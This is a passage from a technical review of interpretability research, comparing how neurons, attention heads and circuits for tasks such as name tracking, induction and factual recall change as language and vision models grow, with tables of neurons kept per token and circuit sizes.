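| 100,000 | 410 | 0.41% | 31 | 1.2 | 0 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,620 | 0.16% | 311 | 20 | 0 |

Feature 100 accounts for 69% of its neuron's variance in the smallest network, 97% in the next and 99.7% in the largest. Feature 500 starts in superposition and has a Rosetta neuron only in the largest network, while feature 5,000 stays in superposition throughout. In the model, more isolated neurons also match more closely across networks. If two networks' neurons for the same feature both have isolation $s$, their expected correlation is $s/(1+s)$. For feature 100, this correlation rises from 0.69 at the smallest network size to 0.97 at the next.

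The prediction for a fixed feature goes well beyond what Dravid and colleagues measured. They assume that the number of features grows at least as fast as the number of neurons, so the crowded majority is partly an assumption of the model. The theory also doesn't determine $\beta$, so it explains why the exponent is below 1 but not why it is about 0.6. The researchers tested their matching procedure on artificial neurons to which they had assigned the predicted isolation, and it recovered the expected trends. But they had not trained those neurons, and they say the trends still need to be derived from how networks learn.

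Removing other features from a neuron can raise its isolation only so far, because the noise is fixed. Once the neuron represents only one feature, its isolation can increase tenfold only if the variance caused by that feature increases tenfold. It isn't clear that neurons for familiar features in large models become that much more active.

The model also makes predictions only about the best neuron for each feature, not about how many others carry a weaker version of the same signal. A larger network could therefore have a very clean neuron for repeated names and still use hundreds of others for part of the work.

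### Neurons that split into finer concepts

Cammarata, who started OpenAI's project on describing neurons and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, disagrees that most neurons are mixtures of unrelated features. Cammarata's essay revisits InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet), whose last layer had seemed almost impossible to interpret. After Cammarata added newer architectural features, without changing the model's size or training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.

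Cammarata then trained versions of this network over a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons were broadly understandable at every size, but they were more specific in larger networks. A small network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one had separate neurons for many specific cars.

*推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese technology press, describes a more extreme experiment. Cammarata cut an early layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. The layer had no residual stream, so information could not bypass it. All ten neurons were still readable, but broader. One responded to curves and loops in general, replacing ten detectors for curves at different angles, and two others covered round shapes.

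The effect of extra room is therefore different from what happens when it relieves superposition:

| | Small network | Large network |
|---|---|---|
| Superposition is relieved | One neuron for cats and cars | One neuron for cats, another for cars |
| A neuron splits | One neuron for all cars | Separate neurons for taxis, vans and sports cars |

When superposition is relieved, a polysemantic neuron that responds to both cats and cars is replaced by separate monosemantic neurons, so a cat no longer causes a false reading of "car". Neuron splitting starts with a neuron that has a single meaning, such as "car", and divides it into more specific neurons, such as one for taxis. The larger network gains detail, but no false reading is removed, because a taxi is a car.

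The two cases are harder to tell apart if nobody knows the right list of features. If "taxi" and "van" are separate features, the small network's car neuron represents both and can't distinguish them. Cammarata separates the cases by why features share a neuron. In superposition, unrelated features share one because they seldom occur together, and many other combinations would have worked almost as well. A broad neuron groups similar things, so two small networks trained separately should both have a car neuron, but there is no particular reason to expect both to combine cats with cars.

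Even the standard example of a neuron that responds to unrelated things, the InceptionV1 neuron for cats and cars, is now in dispute. According to 高, Cammarata now thinks that this neuron detects V shapes, including the pointed faces of foxes, jets of flame and the fronts of cars, and that round shapes suppress it. A neuron can thus look polysemantic because researchers have not thought of the right concept. They can also mistake a polysemantic neuron for one with a single concept, since a sufficiently inventive observer can find something in common between almost any two things.

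Cammarata calls it recursive generalization when a neuron's meaning grows through a series of related steps. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. Knowing these steps makes the neuron easier to understand. But if a later layer uses the neuron to detect "iy", the phrase "do it yourself" still causes a false positive.

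The experiment with ten neurons is also limited evidence against superposition theory. In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, features share dimensions only if they are rare, and a network without room for all its common features leaves some out. Curves and round shapes occur in most photographs, so they are common features. A stronger test would reduce the number of neurons in a layer whose features are rare.

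Cammarata counts each neuron's positive and negative activity separately and roughly estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open language model with 32 billion parameters, about 90% have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. These percentages depend on how much weak activity one includes and on what counts as one job. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at neurons' outputs instead and also found that neurons rarely contribute two unrelated concepts at once. Cammarata reports similar results in much larger language models, but the controlled comparison across model sizes used vision models.

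These figures are difficult to reconcile with the earlier vision study, in which people found newer designs no easier to interpret than GoogLeNet. Cammarata blames weak tools for much of the field's pessimism, and the study's participants had only a handful of example images to work from. However, they had to predict how a unit would respond to new images, which can be harder than recognising a plausible description.

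The results of Dravid and colleagues raise a similar question. If nearly all neurons have understandable meanings, why does only a shrinking minority recur across models? Splitting may be the answer, because two networks could divide the same concept differently. One might have separate neurons for taxis, vans and sports cars, and another for cars seen from the front, the side and behind. Every neuron would have a clear meaning, but few would have an exact match in the other network. Splitting would not explain why GPT-5.4 found a single meaning in a falling share of the unmatched neurons, unless the 20 images that most activate each neuron became a poorer guide to what it does.

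### How splitting changes the number of units a task needs

Splitting neurons into more specific ones can make a task need more neurons or fewer, depending on how fine the task's distinctions are. In an invented example, a network with 1,000 neurons has one for all cars, and a network with 100,000 has 20, each for a different kind of car. The smaller network recognises a taxi by combining its neurons for "car", "yellow" and "sign on the roof".

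| Task | Small network | Large network |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a car in the picture? | 1 neuron (0.1%) | 20 neurons (0.02%) |
| Is there a taxi in the picture? | 3 neurons (0.3%) | 1 neuron (0.001%) |

For the broad task, the number of neurons used rises twentyfold, even though their share of the network falls. For the narrow task, both the number and the share fall. The mechanism also becomes more dedicated to that task, since the small network would also use its "yellow" neuron for bananas and sunflowers.

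Ablation could easily make the large network's car mechanism look diffuse, even though each neuron detects a different kind of car. Removing the small network's only car neuron ruins its performance on every picture of a car. If the 20 kinds are equally common, removing one of the large network's neurons affects only 5% of those pictures, so each neuron seems almost dispensable. A researcher could distinguish specialized neurons from redundant copies by checking where the errors occur. Removing one of 20 copies would weaken the signal slightly for every car, while removing the taxi neuron would cause errors mainly on taxis.

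The number of neurons a task needs therefore depends on the test inputs. If all the test pictures show taxis, the broad task needs one neuron in both networks. In the Mary-and-John task, a neuron for repeated names might split into neurons for people, cities and companies, but sentences about people would still need only one of them. If it split by the language of the name instead, the number needed would depend on how many languages the test names came from.

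Splitting of this kind should leave the number of neurons needed for any single input about the same, because a picture of one taxi needs one car neuron in either network. Splitting alone therefore can't explain the finding in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) that larger language models need more neurons for each token, though a smaller share of their total.

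## The share and the number of neurons used per token

On any one token, most of a language model's neurons are only weakly active, a property called activation sparsity. To estimate roughly how much of the model is in use, researchers silence the weakly active neurons and measure how much worse its predictions become.

### Keeping only the strongest neurons

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues ran this test on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, to support the claim in Cammarata's essay that neurons are already clean. A mixture-of-experts model divides each layer's neurons into groups called experts, and a router chooses a few experts to process each token, whereas an ordinary (dense) model uses every neuron in a layer for every token. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the experts chosen for a token have 4,096 neurons per layer in total.

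For each token, the researchers kept the 320 most strongly activated of these neurons in each layer and set the other 3,776 to zero, so a neuron silenced on one token could be active on the next. The loss rose by 2.9%. If the loss started at 2, this increase lowers the typical probability of the correct next token by about 6% of its value.

The 320 neurons are 7.8% of those in the chosen experts, but the researchers left unchanged a shared expert that also processes every token. inneratom-ai calculates that the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons once the shared expert is included. Ranking all the active neurons together lowers this to 12% for the same rise in loss. The choice of ranking can therefore change the result by a third, and with a better ranking, even fewer neurons might be enough.

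Tigges and colleagues also found that strong activations are the easiest to interpret. Given a short description of a neuron, a language model could distinguish text that activates it from random text with 95% accuracy. Most of a neuron's influence came from the top and bottom 3% of its range of activity, so a description that covers only those extremes may be good enough.

### The same loss budget in 23 models

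inneratom-ai measured how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep per token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%. The models had 270 million to 35 billion parameters, and 17 of them were dense. In all four dense families, larger models needed more neurons per token but a smaller share of their total.

In Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. The largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needs is higher by a factor of

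$$36\times\frac{21.5}{37.9}\approx 20$$

To keep the number at its original 14,000, the share would have had to fall to about 1%.

The table gives the results for each family. Some families cover a much wider range of sizes than others, so the last column, calculated from the other columns, gives the average rise per doubling in model size.

| Family | Parameters | Neurons kept per token | Total rise | Rise per doubling of parameters |
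|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× | about 60% |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× | about 50% |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× | about 35% |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× | about 20% |

The families differ even after this adjustment, so parameter count alone does not determine how many neurons a model needs.

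These numbers count the neurons used across all layers, so a model can have a higher count just because it has more layers. inneratom-ai found that the extra layers explained most of the increase between two mixture-of-experts models in the Granite family. If larger models spread the same computation over more layers, as Csordás and colleagues suggest, the number of neurons per token could rise without any single layer using more neurons.

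inneratom-ai invited criticism from Goodfire, the company where Tigges and Cammarata work, but Goodfire does not appear to have replied publicly as of early December 2026.

### Other measurements across sizes

Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, judged models by their accuracy on nine sets of test questions instead of their loss on general text. In each layer, they kept just enough of the strongest neurons to make up a chosen fraction of the layer's total activity. They looked for the smallest share of neurons that preserved 99% of the model's original accuracy. The table combines some of their results with the number of neurons in each model.

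| Model | Neurons in the model | Share kept | Neurons kept per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 180,000 | 50% | 89,000 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 348,000 | 41% | 144,000 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 737,000 | 31% | 225,000 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1,333,000 | 26% | 345,000 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 131,000 | 56% | 73,000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 459,000 | 48% | 221,000 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 251,000 | 50% | 124,000 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 396,000 | 29% | 114,000 |
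| Qwen2.5 32B | 1,769,000 | 34% | 608,000 |

In Gemma 3, the share of neurons used per token also falls as models grow, while the number rises. Much of the rise comes from added layers. Between the 1-billion and 27-billion-parameter models, the number of layers grows 2.4-fold, while the number of neurons kept in each layer grows only 1.6-fold, from about 3,400 to 5,600. The Qwen2.5 models are less regular. The 3-billion-parameter model needs fewer neurons than the 1.5-billion-parameter one, and the largest model needs a bigger share than the 3-billion-parameter one. Szatkowski and colleagues suggest that this is partly because width and depth do not increase together in that family.

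The number of neurons needed depends on training as well as size. The Gemma figures above are for models trained only to predict text. After further training to follow instructions, the largest model needed about 213,000 neurons instead of 345,000, while the number for the 1-billion-parameter model hardly changed.

In *Sparsing Law*, Luo, Song and colleagues (2024) trained their own models so that they could change one factor at a time. The main set had five sizes, from 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters, with about the same ratio of width to depth. They removed the neurons with the smallest outputs until perplexity ($e$ raised to the power of the loss) rose by 1%. They repeated this during training to estimate the share of neurons each model would need after unlimited training.

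That share hardly changed with model size. From the smallest model to the largest, it fell by 2.7 percentage points in models with SiLU, a smooth function similar to ReLU, and rose by 1.7 points in models with ReLU. Individual tokens also activated about the same share of neurons in models of different sizes. In the ReLU models, the number of neurons needed must therefore have grown at least as fast as the total.

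One possible reason the share falls in Gemma 3 but not in these models is that Luo and colleagues covered only a 12-fold range of sizes, all at the small end. The amount of training may also matter. In their SiLU models, the share of neurons needed rose during training towards a limit, and smaller models approached the limit sooner, so a large released model may need a smaller share partly because it is further from its limit. The models' shape is a less likely explanation. Among their ReLU models, deeper, narrower ones needed a smaller share, but Gemma 3's width grows faster than its depth, which should have made the share rise.

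The share of neurons that a model needs can fall without the model using its neurons more selectively, because extra neurons that never activate lower the share and leave the model's mechanism unchanged. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that in some layers of OPT-66B, a model with 66 billion parameters, more than 70% of neurons never activated on a large and varied collection of text.

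### How routing can make neurons look selective

In a mixture-of-experts model, each neuron processes only the tokens that the router sends to its expert. A neuron that would respond to both programming code and French will look monosemantic if the router sends only code to that expert, because every example of the neuron's activity will be code.

inneratom-ai tested for this effect in two mixture-of-experts models. The neurons' strongest activations fell on only a few distinct tokens, but only when the measurement used the tokens that the router had sent them. Grouping the same tokens with k-means, a standard method for sorting similar items into clusters, made the neurons look almost as selective. Much of the apparent selectivity in these two models therefore came from sorting the tokens.

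The selectivity is real in normal use, because the neuron in the example never processes French there. But it comes from the router and the neuron together, so it would be wrong to expect the same neuron to be equally clean in a dense model. inneratom-ai has not yet run the check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. That model's choice of experts depends much less on which token it is processing, so sorting may explain less of the selectivity there.

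Herbst, Wermter and Lee, in *The Expert Strikes Back*, compared experts with dense layers using probes limited to a few neurons, the method that "Finding Neurons in a Haystack" applied to Pythia. They found that neurons in experts were consistently less polysemantic, and that the difference grew when the router chose a smaller fraction of the experts. They think sparse routing pushes neurons towards a single meaning during training. Sorting tokens among experts could produce some of this difference without any change in the neurons, so repeating the comparison with k-means groups would be useful.

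A mixture-of-experts model can also gain neurons without increasing the number that can be active on one token. This happens when a developer adds experts but the router still chooses the same number of them.

### From general text to a fixed task

The rising number of neurons per token is weak evidence that larger models use more diffuse circuits for the same task, because predicting general text involves many tasks and a larger model performs more of them. After "The Danube flows through Vienna, Bratislava and", a small model might predict only that some city comes next, while a large one predicts "Budapest". The large model needs neurons for this extra knowledge, even if it uses fewer than the small model to recognise the list of cities.

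The loss budget adds to the problem because it depends on the model's original loss. If a small model has a loss of 3 and a large one has a loss of 2, a 2.9% budget lets the loss rise by 0.087 in the small model but by only 0.058 in the large one, so the large model has to stay closer to its original predictions. This can't fully explain why the number of neurons rises with model size, because the 1% perplexity budget of Luo and colleagues lets the loss rise by about 0.01 in every model, and their larger ReLU models still needed more neurons.

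Even when both models are allowed the same rise in loss, each is judged against its own original performance. In the example, the large model still has a loss of about 2.06 after the test, far below the small model's 3. For a fixed task, we would want to know how many neurons the large model needs to predict as well as the small one. That number could be much lower than inneratom-ai measured, and perhaps even lower than the number the small model needs.

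Szatkowski and colleagues test every model on the same questions, which is closer to a fixed task. But a larger model usually answers more of them correctly, so it has more correct answers to preserve. Restricting the test to questions that all the models answer correctly, as Venkatesh did for factual recall, would remove this difference.

The share of neurons needed also depends on the task. In LLaDA-8B, a language model that fills in a whole passage over several steps, Szatkowski and colleagues could preserve accuracy with 17% of the neurons on questions about everyday physical situations, but needed 49% on questions about what a pronoun refers to. The forum post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) raises a similar concern about the results of Tigges and colleagues. It asks which texts they used and proposes further tests on nonsense, prompts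 designed to bypass a model's safety training, and patterns that the model must learn from the prompt.

An average over general text can also hide complete failure on a narrow task. Suppose that one token in 1,000 depends on the mechanism for the Mary-and-John sentence, and that silencing the weakly active neurons raises the loss on those tokens from 0.1 to 5. The average loss rises by only 0.005, or about 0.25% if it was 2 before. That is well below the allowed 2.9%, even though the model could no longer perform the task.

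A task's circuit can have fewer or more neurons than the number kept per token. Most of the neurons kept on a token may have nothing to do with the task, and the selection can leave out a weakly active neuron that the task needs. The circuit also has to cover all of the task's inputs, which may use different neurons, as in the network with a separate neuron for each kind of car.

A direct test would give models of different sizes the same Mary-and-John sentences and rank neurons by their effect on the logit difference instead of by how active they are. It would then count how many neurons each model needs to reach the same logit difference. This count would not show whether the neurons are readable or dedicated to the task. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but that most of these neurons represent concepts related to the fact.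 One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B has an easily understood output, promoting the word "John", but it does this for two unrelated facts, one about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the other about the author of the fourth Gospel.

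## Heads and connections needed for one task at different sizes

In an early comparison, *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) tested Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters on the Mary-and-John task and three others. For each model and task, they searched for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance, then counted its attention heads and feed-forward layers. Larger models tended to have larger circuits on all four tasks, with correlations between model size and circuit size of 0.6 to 0.9.

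The models that could complete the Mary-and-John sentences did so in much the same steps, so the extra units probably help with existing steps more than they add new ones. But the correlations are only a rough guide, because they come from a handful of models and each model's circuit size is an average over its whole training run, including early stages when it could not yet do the task. The smallest model never learned the Mary-and-John task.

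### Removing heads until the model fails

Venkatesh tested larger models from two families, Pythia and Qwen2.5. The tasks were the Mary-and-John task, induction on random tokens, and factual recall with prompts such as "The capital of France is". Venkatesh removed each model's heads greedily, starting with the most important one, and counted how many removals it took to reduce performance by 80%.

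| Model | Heads in the model | Mary-and-John | Induction | Facts this model knows | Facts the whole family knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 144 | 5 | cannot do it | 135 | 135 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 384 | 2 | 22 | 36 | 50 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 1,024 | 3 | 28 | 4 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 336 | 1 | 2 | 1 or 8 | 1 or 8 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 336 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 784 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

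The paper gives inconsistent removal counts for factual recall in the smallest Qwen2.5 model. The count is one in the results table and in one sentence of the text, but eight in another sentence.

The number of heads needed for each of the three tasks rises between the two larger Pythia models when both are tested on the same facts. The share of heads needed falls on all three tasks because the larger model has 2.7 times as many heads in total.

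| Task | Pythia 160M | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary-and-John | 3.5% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| Induction | cannot do it | 5.7% | 2.7% |
| Facts the whole family knows | 94% | 13% | 9% |

The smallest Pythia model doesn't fit a rising trend, since it needed more removals than the 1.4-billion-parameter model on both tasks it could do. But it may be too weak for a fair comparison, because it knew only 91 of the 493 facts and did worse than random guessing on induction.

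The low counts for the Mary-and-John task also need caution. The average logit differences in the three Pythia models were 0.29, 0.41 and 0.55, which makes the right name roughly 1.3, 1.5 and 1.7 times as likely as the wrong one, and such a slight preference is easy to cancel. Even in a model that performs the task well, the number of heads that must be removed to break the task can be much smaller than the number that take part. If a mechanism has several steps in sequence, removing the heads for one step is enough to stop it.

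For factual recall, as described earlier, the choice of facts reverses the trend with size. The largest Pythia model needs 4 removals on its full set of facts and 93 on the shared facts. This may be partly because accuracy falls only when a wrong answer's score overtakes the right answer's. The average gap between those scores was 1.10 on the shared facts and 0.65 on the full set. If every removal narrowed the gap by 0.01, the shared facts would take 110 removals and the full set 65.

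That gap is far too small to explain the difference between 93 and 4. The model may also use different heads for less familiar facts, since its most important head was in the seventeenth layer for the shared facts and in the fifth for the full set. The gap also can't explain why the count on shared facts rose from 50 to 93 between the two larger models, because the gap was slightly smaller in the larger of the two. This rise is the study's best evidence that factual recall becomes more diffuse with size. But it covers only part of the mechanism, because Venkatesh left the feed-forward layers intact, and earlier research suggests that models store many of their facts there.

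### Heads that share keys and values

An attention head compares a query, computed at the current position, with a key at each earlier position. It then copies information, called a value, mostly from the positions whose keys match best. In Pythia, every head has its own queries, keys and values. Qwen2.5 uses grouped-query attention, in which groups of six or seven heads have separate queries but share one set of keys and values. This reduces the memory needed to run the model.

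Venkatesh argues that this design predicts a circuit's concentration better than size does. One to six removals were enough for every task in Qwen2.5, apart from the disputed eight, while Pythia needed between 2 and 135. Size also made little difference within Qwen2.5, even though the largest model has 14 times as many parameters as the smallest.

However, a removal in Qwen2.5 is a bigger intervention than one in Pythia, because removing a shared set of keys and values disables all six or seven heads that depend on it. On the Mary-and-John task, the five highest-scoring heads in each Qwen2.5 model all belong to a single group, so their scores seem to reflect the same removal counted five times.

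Counting silenced heads instead of removals makes the two families look more alike on induction. Six removals could silence up to 36 of the 336 heads (11%) in the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and up to 42 of the 784 (5%) in the 7-billion-parameter model. The shares in Pythia were 5.7% and 2.7%. The families still differ on factual recall, where seven heads are far fewer than 50 or 93.

In the two larger Qwen2.5 models, the critical group is in the first layer for both the Mary-and-John task and factual recall, which raises another doubt. Every later layer depends on the first layer's output to the residual stream, so damage there could disrupt almost anything the model does. The 1.5-billion-parameter model has only two groups per layer, so removing one disables half of the first layer's attention.

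Venkatesh's tables also show that in each of these two models, the same group matters most for both tasks. Tracking names and recalling capital cities have little in common, so this group probably does something basic that most text requires.

As a control, Venkatesh removed a random head from a middle layer, which did no harm. This shows that the first-layer group is unusually important, but not that it is specific to the task. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* describes a way to tell the difference. In its experiment, a model with 51 million parameters learned from short stories and also had to recall a code word from earlier in the text. The table shows the effect of removing heads from the model's first layer.

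| Heads removed from the first layer | Accuracy on the code word | Loss on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 1.71 |
| Four selected heads | 15% | 1.82 |
| All 16 heads | 13% | 3.96 |

Removing the four heads and removing the whole layer have almost the same effect on accuracy on the code word. Only the loss on ordinary text shows that the four heads are fairly specific to the task, while removing the whole layer severely damages the model in general. The same check on Qwen2.5 would show whether Venkatesh found a circuit for the task or a part the model needs in general.

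The two families also differ in training data, tokenizer and training recipe, and only Qwen2.5 received the factual prompts in question-and-answer form. Venkatesh acknowledges that isolating the effect of attention design would require models otherwise trained the same way.

A further claim is that factual recall in Qwen2.5 abruptly comes to depend on a single bottleneck as the model grows from 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. Whether this is true depends on which of the inconsistent figures for the smallest model is correct. If that model needs eight removals, the mechanism becomes more concentrated, but if it needs one, the bottleneck only moves from the fifth layer to the first.

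Grouped-query attention creates single points of failure because several heads share the same keys and values. But a model that breaks easily at one point does not necessarily have a cleaner mechanism, since the six or seven heads that fail together may be doing quite different things.

### Heads with the right attention pattern

*Spectral Probe-Circuits* also finds small induction circuits in Pythia models, so such circuits don't require shared keys and values. When a token occurs for the second time, an induction head should attend to the token that followed the first occurrence. The study selects heads that give this position at least 50 times as much attention as an even spread would, then removes them together. Removing 11 of the 384 heads in the 410-million-parameter Pythia model cut accuracy from 3.7% to zero. In the 1-billion-parameter model, removing 3 of the 128 heads cut it from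 4.05% to 0.25%.

The drop from 11 heads to 3 is weak evidence that the larger model's circuit is more concentrated. That model has fewer heads, but each has 256 dimensions instead of 64. Lowering the attention threshold from 50 times to 10 times also raises the larger model's count from 3 to 11.

These counts also cover only the last step of induction. The selected heads rely on earlier ones that record which token came before each position. In the 1-billion-parameter model, removing eight of these earlier heads, none of them among the original three, also cut accuracy to zero. Both groups are necessary, so the circuit has at least 11 heads.

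Another problem is that the models could barely do the task. Before any removal, their accuracy was between 1% and 16%, which is well above chance but leaves little room to measure a drop. In one control run, removing 11 random heads from the relevant layers of the 1-billion-parameter model raised accuracy from 4% to 36%, while eight other random selections averaged 8%.

The 160-million-parameter Pythia model's accuracy on induction depends heavily on the details of the test. It did worse than random guessing in Venkatesh's version and was right 4.7% of the time in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*. It was right at least 92.9% of the time in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, where a sequence of five tokens repeats instead of a single token. A count of heads from one version may therefore be a poor guide to the count in another.

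*Spectral Probe-Circuits* also reports that a constant 17% to 19% of heads do identifiable specialised work in models with 124 million to 410 million parameters. The share is constant mostly because the study classified only the top 21% of heads in each model (30 of 144 or 80 of 384), and nearly all of those heads fitted a known type.

### How backup heads distort removal tests

Wang and colleagues found that some heads in GPT-2 small take over a job only after a researcher removes the heads that normally do it. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reviews evidence of this compensation in other models, where researchers call it the Hydra effect.

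Suppose one head provides the whole signal for a task, and a backup head provides 70% of it if the first is missing. Removing the first head lowers performance by only 30%, so a researcher has to remove both to lower it by at least 80%, and would count two heads even though the intact model uses one.

The distortion can be much larger if researchers rank the heads by removing each one alone. Removing the backup head has no effect while the main head is present, so it ranks near the bottom. A researcher who works down the list might remove dozens of irrelevant heads before reaching it. If larger models have more backup heads, or more heads in total, the number of heads counted could rise even if the mechanism in the intact model stays the same.

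Adding up the effects of removing heads one at a time can underestimate their combined effect. In the model that recalls code words, removing each of the four task heads separately lowered accuracy by 1, 4, 7 and 25 percentage points, or 37 in total, while removing them together lowered it by 69 points. The heads may compensate for one another, or the model may keep giving the right answer until the signal becomes quite weak.

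### Connections needed to copy a sequence

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* counts the connections between components instead of the components. A connection exists wherever one head or feed-forward layer can read what an earlier one wrote to the residual stream. The task is a form of induction. The input is five random words, a sixth word, ten other words and then the first five again, and the model has to predict the sixth word.

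To find circuits, the researchers used ACDC, an algorithm that tests one connection at a time. It replaces the signal on that connection with the signal from a similar prompt in which the five words do not repeat. If the model's output changes by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC permanently deletes the connection. The researchers extracted 15 circuits from each of five Pythia models, 75 in total, using three random samples from each of five sets of words. Four sets differed in how common their words were, and the fifth was mixed.

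The table gives the average over each model's 15 circuits, followed by the size of a single circuit that the researchers extracted with the same threshold in every model.

| Pythia model | Possible connections | Average number kept | Share kept | Number kept at a common threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 1,324 | 409 | 30.9% | 590 |
| 160M | 11,467 | 1,407 | 12.3% | 1,396 |
| 410M | 80,581 | 3,581 | 4.4% | 2,073 |
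| 1B | 10,009 | 915 | 9.1% | 1,425 |
| 1.4B | 80,581 | 2,277 | 2.8% | 2,097 |

The share of possible connections kept falls steeply from the smallest model to the largest, but much of this drop comes from growth in the number of possible connections. That number rises roughly with the square of the number of heads, because each head can read from all the heads in earlier layers. From the 160-million-parameter model to the 1.4-billion-parameter one, the number of possible connections increases sevenfold, while the number kept increases by about 60%. The 1-billion-parameter model keeps fewer connections than either, probably because it has only 128 heads.

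The average numbers also depend on the thresholds, which the researchers chose separately for each model. They looked for small circuits that still reproduced the model's output well, and screened candidates for an expected range of sizes. A lower threshold keeps more connections. The 410-million-parameter model had the lowest threshold, which helps explain why its circuits are the largest.

The 410-million-parameter and 1.4-billion-parameter models have the same number of layers and heads, and so the same possible connections, but the larger model is twice as wide. At the common threshold, the smaller model's circuit has 2,073 connections and the larger model's has 2,097, so in this comparison doubling the width made almost no difference to the number of connections the task needed.

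This comparison uses only one circuit per model, and the same threshold may not produce equally accurate circuits in both. A connection can also carry more information in a wider model, so the number of connections does not measure how many features or neurons the task uses.

The researchers repeated the experiment with a grammar task, in which the model chooses between "is" and "are" after a phrase such as "The curtains near the scaffold". The circuits were much smaller. The models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters had the same threshold on this task, and their circuits averaged 99, 133 and 151 connections. The 1.4-billion-parameter model's circuit had 386, but its threshold was lower.

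Head counts for the copying task follow a similar pattern. About 98 of the 144 heads take part in the circuits of the 160-million-parameter model, compared with about 170 of 384 in the 1.4-billion-parameter model, so the number rises but the share falls from 68% to 44%. Venkatesh broke induction in the same 1.4-billion-parameter model with only 22 removals. The tasks differ slightly, but much of the gap is probably because Venkatesh counted the removals that break the behaviour rather than the heads that reproduce it.

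### Different circuits for the same computation

ACDC found a different circuit for the task each time, even within the same model, so the size of a circuit is not a good measure of how diffuse the mechanism is. Even when the words were equally common, two circuits from the 160-million-parameter model shared only 59% of the connections that appeared in either, and two from the 1.4-billion-parameter model shared only about 38%.

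Despite these differences, the circuits did the same job. A circuit extracted from one sample of words was about as accurate on another sample of equally common words as on its own, with ratios between 0.99 and 1.02. Some connections appeared only in circuits for words of a particular frequency, but they did not seem to form a special mechanism for rare or common words. Adding them to a shared core helped with the other sets of words 81% to 97% as much as with their own.

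The researchers also took a model's internal state at the end of one prompt and inserted it as the model processed another prompt, whose words were rarer or more common. In the four larger models, the output then followed the first prompt at least 94% of the time, about as often as when both prompts used equally common words. This test does not rely on ACDC, so it is good evidence that the models represent the answer the same way for rare and common words.

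To check whether these methods might miss a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers either to copy from the prompt or to answer from a memorised table, depending on the prompt's first token. Removing attention heads impaired only copying, and removing feed-forward layers impaired only answering from the table. ACDC found circuits with little overlap for the two rules, and the connections specific to one rule did not help with the other. The methods can therefore detect separate mechanisms, at least in a small model where the two rules clearly depend on different components.

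One model can yield several circuits, depending on the order in which ACDC tests connections. Suppose head A passes a signal to heads B and C, both pass it on to head D, and either B or C is enough. If ACDC tests B first, it deletes B's connections because C is enough, and then has to keep C's. If it tests C first, it keeps B's instead. The extracted circuit has three heads in both cases, although four take part in the intact model. With ten interchangeable heads in the middle, twelve would take part, but the extracted circuit would still have three. A concentrated mechanism and a diffuse one can therefore produce circuits of the same size.

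Extracting a second circuit may add proportionally more connections in larger models. Based on the overlaps above, two circuits from the 160-million-parameter model together contain about 1,770 distinct connections, about 26% more than the roughly 1,410 in a typical circuit. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, two circuits contain about 3,290, about 44% more than the typical 2,280.

Some of those additions could be noise, because a connection whose effect is close to the threshold may survive in one extraction and not in the next. The researchers compared ACDC's choices with a separate measure of importance, and most of the connections that appeared for only one set of words ranked too low on that measure to belong in a circuit of the same size.

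The models also don't seem to contain complete spare copies of the mechanism. When the researchers removed a circuit and kept everything else, accuracy fell to zero for 69 of the 75 circuits and to 0.44% for the other six. The alternative circuits must therefore share some essential parts. The researchers think the models may have several independent pathways, but say that testing this would require removing more than one circuit.

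Keeping only the connections that appeared for all five sets of words does not solve the problem. These connections recovered 67% of a full circuit's accuracy in the 160-million-parameter model but only 14% in the 1.4-billion-parameter one. Connections that appeared for at least three of the five sets closed at least 99% of the remaining gap in the four larger models. The researchers recommend extracting several circuits and keeping the connections that most of them share.

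Listing heads instead of connections can hide how incomplete a circuit is. A researcher who keeps a head usually keeps everything it sends to later layers, including connections that ACDC would delete. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the connections common to all five sets give about 12% accuracy on their own. Keeping everything their heads send to later layers raises accuracy to about 97%.

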